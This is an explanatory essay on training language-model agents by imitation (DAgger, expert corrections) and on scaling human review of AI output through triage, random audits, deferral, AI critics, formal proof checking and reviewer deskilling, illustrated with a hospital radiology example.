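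In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far bug-fixing agents diverged from an expert model after training on its recorded solutions. They ran the agents and the expert on ten problems and compared their histories turn by turn. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing, while separate runs by the expert stayed close to one another.

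### DAgger, round by round

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the expert's answers in the situations that the learner actually reaches. Their algorithm is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert does the task a few times, and the learner trains on the recordings by supervised learning.
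2. The learner does the task itself.
3. The expert goes through the situations that the learner reached and gives the action she would have taken in each.
4. Those pairs of situation and action join all the earlier ones in the training set.
5. The learner trains again on the whole set, and the process returns to step 2.

After the last round, the developers test the versions and keep the best. In step 3 of the hospital example, a radiologist would see the moment after the agent opened the three-year-old film and label it "go back and open last week's". The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so the learner spends less time in situations that only a very poor version would reach.

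Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A human expert supplied the right steering for each image. When the learner trained only on the expert's laps, more laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner that copied its runs often got stuck right against obstacles, where the expert had never been. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but the expert then labeled those situations with the moves that would free it.

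The benefit was smaller when earlier mistakes had less influence on later inputs. In a test on handwritten words, the learner identified each letter from its image and its own guess at the previous letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%.

### From 25 mistakes to half a mistake

Let $T$ be the number of steps in a task and $\epsilon$ the learner's average error rate per step when it follows the expert's path. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run, with a cost of 1 for each wrong step. For a learner trained only on the expert's runs, the guarantee is

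$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.01 over 50 steps, the last term is $50^2 \times 0.01 = 25$. A learner can have an average error rate of 0.01 if it is wrong half the time at the first step and never again while it stays on the expert's path. If it can't recover from that first mistake, half of its runs go wrong at all 50 steps, for an average of 25 mistakes per run.

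Mistakes do less damage than that in most tasks. Ross and colleagues cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Their formula gives about 9.4 mistakes at the same error rate and length.

For DAgger, the guarantee is

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon + \text{a constant}$$

In this bound, $\epsilon$ is the error rate that the best single version could achieve across all the situations collected during training. The new quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If she can correct the mistake at once, $u$ is 1 and the middle term is $1 \times 50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$. If the mistake adds 5 to the total cost, the term is 2.5. If nobody can undo it, $u$ can be as large as 50, which makes the term 25 again. An agent can go back after opening the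 wrong film, but it may not be able to undo the consequences of sending a wrong report to the referring doctor.

The drop from 25 to 0.5 also assumes that the learner can reach an error rate of 0.01 in the more varied situations that its own mistakes create. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, notes that DAgger's bounds depend, among other conditions, on the loss the learner can achieve in those situations. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the proof assumes a simple bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't have.

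Imitating recordings may also work better than the first bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses training with the logarithmic loss that SFT uses, instead of a count of wrong actions. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the paper's guarantee doesn't worsen as the task gets longer. Radiologists are less consistent than that, but the result means that a hospital doesn't necessarily need DAgger just because a task is long.

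### Supervised training inside a process that is not

Each retraining in DAgger is supervised learning, but under the four-question test, the examples depend on the learner. Ross and colleagues call this a "non-i.i.d. supervised learning problem", where "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) is the usual assumption that examples come independently from a fixed source.

Examples held back from one round cover only the situations an earlier version reached, so the hospital has to test each new version by running it on whole cases.

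### Switching to an expert in mid-task

In DAgger, the expert labels each step separately, and nobody sees where the expert's actions would have led. Lauffer and colleagues let the expert finish the job instead. The learner starts fixing a bug, and at a random turn no later than the thirtieth, the expert takes over with access to the full history. In one run, the learner failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the learner only on the expert's part. They called these runs on-policy expert corrections, where "on-policy" means that the runs start from the learner's own behaviour.

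The expert was a stronger language model. For the learner with 32 billion weights, it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, Lauffer and colleagues report relative gains over ordinary imitation of 14% for a learner with 7 billion weights and 13% for the larger one. The larger learner solved 39.0% of the problems after training on 961 corrections and 961 complete expert runs. That was 23 problems, or 4.6 percentage points, more than after training on 2,000 complete expert runs.

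The benchmark has since become much less trusted. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Faulty tests affect both training methods, so the comparison is probably more reliable than the scores, but chance could still explain part of the 23-problem gap.

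For anyone who records corrections, the most useful finding is that training a learner on its own steps from before the expert stepped in can remove nearly all the benefit. The larger learner solved 31.2% of the problems before this training and 40.0% after training on the best mixture of runs. When the researchers also trained it on its own earlier steps, it solved only 31.8%, even though every run had ended in code that passed the tests. The smaller learner showed no such loss. A hospital should therefore record who took each step, since a correct final report can follow a long stretch of bad work by the agent.

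### DAgger for language-model agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, a random draw determines whether the learner or the expert acts. The expert labels every turn, whoever acts, and the learner trains on those labels. The expert takes 100% of the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. The expert is again a model, with about 30 billion weights, and the learners have 4 and 8 billion.

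The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved, excluding 34 that the researchers couldn't run. In "on-policy distillation", the learner acts alone and the expert model's probabilities serve as a score for each word the learner writes.

| Training | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
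| SFT on the expert's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One switch from learner to expert | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with turns mixed at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat the best older method by 3.9 and 3.6 points. The comparison with SFT is less fair, because SFT had 684 successful runs to train on, while DAgger collected 512 new runs in each of five rounds. When both methods had the same amount of training data, the smaller learner solved 26 of 100 problems after DAgger and at most 20 after SFT.

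Li and colleagues also checked how closely the smaller learner's choices matched the expert's in situations the learner had reached on its own. With SFT, the mismatch fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is the pattern expected from covariate shift, since more training on situations the expert reached doesn't teach the learner what to do in others.

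The method still rarely let the learner act for many turns in a row. With a 40% chance of acting at each turn, the learner would take all of any five consecutive turns only about 1% of the time ($0.4^5$), so long chains of its own mistakes must have been rare in the training data. The version with a single switch allowed longer chains but did worse, so some help along the way may be better than help that comes only late.

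### What it costs a person to take over

A model can label every turn quickly, but a person would take too long. Five rounds of 512 runs, with 30 turns per run, would require 76,800 labels. At one minute per label, a radiologist would need 1,280 hours.

People also find the labels hard to give. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, asked ten people to train a robot to separate one object from a cluster. Each person used two methods. In one, they steered the robot through the task. In the other, they watched its attempts and labelled each position afterwards, as DAgger requires, which meant imagining what each action would have done. After 60 runs, the robots succeeded 60% of the time with steering and 40% with labelling. The labels were often inconsistent, and Laskey and colleagues concluded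 that participants struggled to give corrections after the event.

In their simulations, which used a perfect expert, DAgger did better when the learner was a simple model that couldn't fully copy the expert. The advantage disappeared with a more flexible model and enough data.

*HG-DAgger* (2018) addresses the labelling problem by letting the person take control whenever the learner seems to be going wrong. The person then sees the effect of each action, but has to watch the whole time. Other systems let the robot signal when it needs help, so the person can do something else until then.

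Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, express the burden of taking over as

$$B = C \times (L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $L$ the time lost in switching to the task and back, and $I$ the time spent acting during each one. Suppose a radiologist needs 4 minutes to read what the agent has done and later return to her own work, and spends 2 minutes putting the case right. Ten takeovers cost her an hour, 40 minutes of it on switching. Five takeovers with 4 minutes of work each would give the agent the same 20 minutes of demonstration for 40 minutes of her time.

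Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots threading rings onto pegs. With the methods that let robots ask for help, participants played a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots continuously instead. The table gives averages per session.

| Method | Who decides when to switch | Takeovers | Actions by the person | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
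|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger needed similar amounts of human action, but SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often. Participants found SafeDAgger more frustrating, and the robots completed fewer tasks with it. *LazyDAgger* (2021) reports up to 79% less switching between robot and human control than SafeDAgger in its own tests. Participants also reported more frustration and mental load with HG-DAgger, which requires constant watching, than with LazyDAgger or ThriftyDAgger.

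ThriftyDAgger hands control to a person when several copies of the learner disagree, which suggests the situation is unfamiliar, or when the estimated chance of success is low. In a separate test with one robot, the robot trained this way completed 73 of 100 tasks alone, compared with 57 when a person chose when to step in during training. But the person took about twice as many actions per task during training with ThriftyDAgger, so the extra demonstrations may explain some of the difference.

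An expert's time may also be better spent correcting the learner's worst attempts. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a small model write several versions of a program for testing computer chips, then gave the worst one to a stronger model to revise. They kept a revision only if a simulator showed that it tested more of the chip. The small model's pass rate eventually exceeded its teacher's by 5.3 percentage points. A hospital has no simulator to rank the agent's attempts or check a radiologist's corrections, so finding the worst attempts and filtering out bad corrections would be harder.

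None of the people in these studies took over from a language model, and Lauffer and colleagues mention human experts only as a possible extension. A radiologist would probably lose more time switching than someone steering a simulated robot, because she would have to read the agent's earlier steps and check which she could trust. She would also need to know when to step in. If every copy of the agent confidently picked the three-year-old film, a system that relied on disagreement between copies wouldn't call her.

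## When there is more output than experts can review, or it is too hard for them to judge

A model drafts a finding in seconds, but a radiologist who spends three minutes checking each one can review only 120 in six hours. A hospital whose model drafts 2,000 findings a day would need about 17 radiologists reviewing six hours a day and doing nothing else. Most hospitals couldn't spare that many, so someone has to decide which drafts a person will see.

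### Two hundred reviews for two thousand drafts

Suppose the hospital can review 200 drafts a day, and 100 of the 2,000 drafts are wrong. As with the old model earlier, reviewers correct 70% of the wrong drafts they see and introduce errors into 1% of the right ones. The hospital could pick the 200 at random or use triage, in which a program flags the drafts most likely to be wrong. For the table, we assume the 200 flagged drafts contain 60 of the 100 wrong ones.

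| Drafts reviewed | Wrong drafts among them | Put right | Right drafts made wrong | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 at random | 10 | 7 | 2 | 95 |
| 200 flagged | 60 | 42 | 1 | 59 |
| All 2,000 | 100 | 70 | 19 | 49 |

Triage achieves about 80% of the error reduction of full review in a tenth of the time. Reviewing the flagged drafts takes ten hours and leaves 41 fewer errors. Reviewing the other 1,800 drafts would take another 90 hours and remove only about ten more errors, because their error rate is 2.2%, not far above the break-even rate of 1.4%.

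These figures may overstate the benefit of triage. A film that is hard for the model to read may also be hard for the radiologist, so her detection rate could be lower on flagged drafts. If it fell to 50%, she would correct 30 errors, which is still four times as many as with random selection. The program should also consider how much harm an error could cause. A draft with a 5% chance of missing a collapsed lung deserves review before one with a 30% chance of a slightly wrong measurement.

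### Why some reviews should still be random

The 40 errors that triage misses are in drafts the program didn't flag. Radiologists can't find them by reviewing flagged drafts, however carefully they work, and the hospital wouldn't notice if the 40 became 80. It needs to audit the unflagged drafts by closely reviewing a random sample of them.

If an audit of 300 randomly drawn drafts finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This is because the chance that $n$ random drafts are all right is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the share of drafts that are wrong, and that chance is about 5% when $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 300. In general, when an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of drafts audited. This limit assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 70%, the limit for 300 drafts rises to about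 1.4%.

The hospital could review 30 random drafts a day in addition to the 200 flagged ones. This would take an extra 90 minutes a day and produce 300 random reviews in ten working days. On most days the audit would correct at most one error, but the hospital could use the resulting estimate of the error rate to decide whether it can keep leaving the unflagged drafts unreviewed.

The audit also makes the training data more representative. Nearly a third of the flagged drafts are wrong, compared with one in twenty overall, and their films are probably harder than average. Training data drawn only from reviews of flagged drafts would include few ordinary chest films and none of the errors the program failed to flag. If the hospital audits 30 of 1,800 unflagged drafts, each one represents 60, so it should count 60 times as much in training as a flagged draft. Such large weights make the result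 sensitive to a single mistake by an auditor. But without the audit, unflagged drafts would have no chance of selection, and no finite weight could correct for their absence.

### Active learning chooses for the model's benefit

Triage picks drafts that are likely to need correcting, while active learning picks inputs whose labels should improve the next model most, so they can select different cases. If a new scanner causes the same mistake on forty scans, triage should send all forty to the radiologist, since forty patients are affected. Active learning might select only five, because labels for the rest would add little to the model's training.

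The simplest way to choose which films an expert labels is uncertainty sampling. If the model gives three films a 98%, 80% and 51% chance of showing an effusion, the expert labels the one at 51%. Another method is to train several models and choose the films on which their predictions differ most. Developers usually collect a batch of labels before retraining, and the most uncertain films may be near-copies of each other, so some methods also include different kinds of film in each batch.

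In a simple example, 1,000 films are ordered by fluid height, and the model has to learn where the radiologist changes from "small" to "moderate". It asks about the middle film, and her answer rules out half the range. Repeating this with the remaining films finds the cut-off in ten questions, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Labels on ten films chosen at random would typically narrow it only to a stretch of about 180. The saving depends on her consistency, because if she gets the first film wrong, the search continues in the wrong half and never returns.

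Choosing films by the model's uncertainty can also waste her time. If a film is too blurred for anyone to read, the model may give it 51%, and her label would be little better than a guess.

### Learning to defer

A model's doubt is a good reason to call an expert only if the expert would do better. In learning to defer, developers train a system to decide which cases to answer itself and which to hand over, using records of both the model's accuracy and the expert's. Let $h(x)$ be the chance that the model is right about film $x$, $m(x)$ the chance that the radiologist is, and $c$ the cost of her time, measured in errors. The system should hand over the film if

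$$m(x) - h(x) > c$$

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about a film with a faint shadow, and the radiologist has a 58% chance. On a film with an unusual implant, the model has a 90% chance and she has a 98% chance. Uncertainty sampling would send her the film with the shadow, but deferral would send her the one with the implant. If she could review only 200 films a day, deferral would send her the 200 where her chance of being right exceeds the model's by the most.

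To estimate $m(x)$, the hospital needs her answers on all kinds of film, including kinds where the model seems reliable. The random audit can supply them if she reads the films without seeing the draft. The rule also treats her accuracy as fixed, but it may change with what the system shows her and which cases it sends.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky allow for this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). They recruited members of the American public online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o. The AI gave a probability $x$ that each statement was true, adjusted so that, for example, about 70% of statements rated 70% were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing $x$. The researchers used these answers to estimate $V(x)$, the chance that a person who sees $x$ judges the statement correctly.

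Someone who followed the AI would be right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. When $x$ was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for following the AI. When $x$ was 24%, following the AI would give 76% accuracy, but the estimate for people was 73%. By this comparison, the AI should decide alone when $x$ is below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide the rest.

The second stage tested five arrangements on new participants. The figure for the AI alone is a calculation.

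| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People who don't see the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People who see it | 72.3% |
| People who see only one of three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its assessment | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see it | 74.9% |

The gain came from dividing the cases well between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's assessment on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. But seeing the assessment helped considerably when people had to decide every case, as they would in a hospital whose rules require a radiologist to sign everything.

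Participants did worse than the confident AI mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while making people take the AI more seriously would have added only 0.1. In earlier research they cite, professional radiologists instead judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. Teaching people about their own error rate might therefore help the public more than it would help radiologists.

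The same method can predict what would happen with a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access got 86.4% of the statements right by itself. The best division of labour would still give people 13.9% of the cases, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's assessment, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The answer key also has mistakes. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, only 8 were genuine.

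The participants weren't experts, whereas a radiologist knows things the model doesn't. The study also counted every mistake equally, but missing a tumour is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The method needs well-calibrated probabilities for yes-or-no answers, which a model that writes paragraphs doesn't automatically provide. A hospital could still make the same comparison for each type of finding before requiring a person to check it.

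### What happened when a company doubled its output

Software companies have already run short of reviewers. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, and a colleague normally reviews each one before it is merged into the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

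| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that were merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, but only part of this was due to AI. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. Total volume rose by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

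The company could easily have concluded that less review did no harm. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about whether the remaining review worked. A merge rate can stay high because the changes are good or because reviewers approve them without checking carefully. Reversals capture only problems that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change, so they miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were in old code or new.

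The company didn't know its error rate before review or what share of errors its reviewers detected. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or people may never have caught many of the errors that lead to reversals, so reviewing less would hardly change the figure. Seeding errors and auditing a random sample could distinguish between these explanations.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of change, which suggests that reviewers were paying less attention in general.

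The findings on speed also conflict. At the company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's on average. It suggests that programmers may give some agents simpler, better-defined tasks, which would explain why the agents look better when averages are compared.

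### When a program can check the proof

Extra reviewers don't help much if few people can judge the work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Experts usually need months or years to review a major result (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). OpenAI had acknowledged in February that it is hard to establish whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

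In mathematics, software can replace some of that reading. Someone can write a proof in Lean, a language in which every step follows explicit rules, and a program then checks each step. If the program accepts the proof, nobody has to search hundreds of pages for a gap in the argument. The proof's length and style don't affect how strictly the program checks it.

An expert still has to read the statement whose proof the program checked, along with the definitions it relies on. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a careless translation left out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, Lean would accept a proof of a trivial statement. Checking a page of statements and definitions is still far less work than checking the whole argument. Lean can't determine whether the result is new or important.

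Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version soon after the October release. If each family has one main result, about 216 had no formal version. If an expert needed a month to read each of those, reading them all would take 18 years of work. OpenAI had helped to formalise the proofs in an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness. For the October release, it warned that results without a formal version could contain errors.

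On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. These corrections show that outside readers can catch errors, but not how many remain, because readers choose the papers that interest them. A random audit would give a better estimate. If specialists closely read 30 of the 216 unformalised results, chosen at random, and found 3 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3.5% to 26%. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

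Chest X-rays have no equivalent of Lean, since no set of rules determines whether a shadow is a tumour. But programs can check parts of a report. They can confirm that the measured height of the fluid fits the hospital's definition of "moderate", that "left" hasn't become "right" in the summary, and that the agent compared the film with last week's. This would leave the radiologist more time for judgements that only she can make. A report could still pass every check and be wrong, for instance if the agent measured a fold of skin instead of fluid.

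### AI critics and their false alarms

Where no formal check exists, a hospital can have a second model criticise the draft. A useful critic makes objections the reviewer can verify, such as "the fluid reaches higher than the draft states, as the marked line shows". She may find it much easier to judge that objection than to notice the problem herself. The traffic-light warnings in Qazi and colleagues' trial worked on a similar principle, but wrong recommendations were common in that trial.

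When errors are rare, false alarms matter more. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones. The radiologist reviews every objection and acts on 90% of the valid ones and 5% of the false ones.

| | 5% of drafts wrong | 1% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound objections per 2,000 drafts | 80 | 16 |
| False objections | 190 | 198 |
| Share of objections that are sound | 30% | 7% |
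| Errors corrected | 72 | 14 |
| Errors introduced | 10 | 10 |

With the better drafting model, she spends nearly eleven hours on 214 objections and ends up with about four fewer errors. She would probably also learn to dismiss objections, including sound ones, since thirteen out of fourteen are mistaken. The hospital would have to raise the critic's threshold for objecting and accept that it will miss more errors.

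A critic's detection rate therefore means little without its false-alarm rate, which Litvak's test of AI reviewers left out.

Critics can also create work instead of saving it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied software projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. Human-written pull requests were merged sooner when the AI had reviewed them, so the extra comments may have been useful. But comment counts and merge times don't show how many errors the AI found or how many of its objections were wrong.

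To find out, researchers could give radiologists a mix of drafts with seeded errors and drafts confirmed to be correct, and randomly assign whether they see the critic's objections. The main outcome should be the number of errors left in the signed reports. The test should include errors that a drafting model makes on its own, since the critic may fail to notice those same errors.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill to review

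All these arrangements assume that experts keep their skills. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI weakens the abilities reviewers need, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to take over when it fails.

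They describe several ways this could happen with AI agents. People who approve one request after another stop reading them. Programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. Beginners may never acquire the knowledge they would need to find a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which developers train models on the judgements of reviewers whose oversight has already deteriorated. This is the problem of missed errors becoming targets, except that the share of missed errors grows over time.

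This position paper draws together other people's research, and the evidence is uneven. Some of it concerns loss of skill, but much of it concerns inattention and misplaced trust, which can affect reviewers who have lost no skill, as in the heart-sound experiment. The distinction matters because a hospital might restore a radiologist's attention with better screens and shorter shifts, but a radiologist who had lost the ability to read films could regain it only through practice.

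Colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, has become a leading medical example of possible skill loss from using AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study at several centres of whether endoscopists risk losing skill after exposure to AI. The study was observational, so the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI. If doctors perform worse without AI after a period of using it, the cause might be lost skill, different patients or a heavier workload. The paper also cites research reporting that automation erodes airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills.

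Even a real decline could reflect a temporary change in habit rather than lost skill. A doctor used to a machine marking suspicious spots may search less carefully on the day it is switched off, then return to her old habits within a week. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, test everyone without it, and test them again after some days of unaided work.

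Others think the loss of skill is manageable. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest harm of its kind to notice. It also calls deskilling the simplest to treat, in principle, by bringing back the practice that AI replaced. This is true only if someone tests people without the AI. A hospital that measures only the quality of signed reports could miss the decline, because good AI drafts would hide it.

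*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who delegate technical tasks may develop other skills, including better judgement, though it says no method is sure to prevent the loss of their technical skills. I doubt that those other skills would be enough for a reviewer. A radiologist with good judgement may know to distrust a draft, but she still has to be able to read the film to correct it.

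The hospital can protect that ability by having each radiologist read 12 of her 120 daily films without a draft. If these take five minutes each instead of three, she loses 24 minutes a day. The same readings can provide independent training targets and, with a second reader, show whether her accuracy is falling. Trainees need more than this, because the readings only give practice in a skill that radiologists learned before the drafting model arrived. A trainee who has only ever edited drafts never learned that skill, so she should learn on films without drafts.
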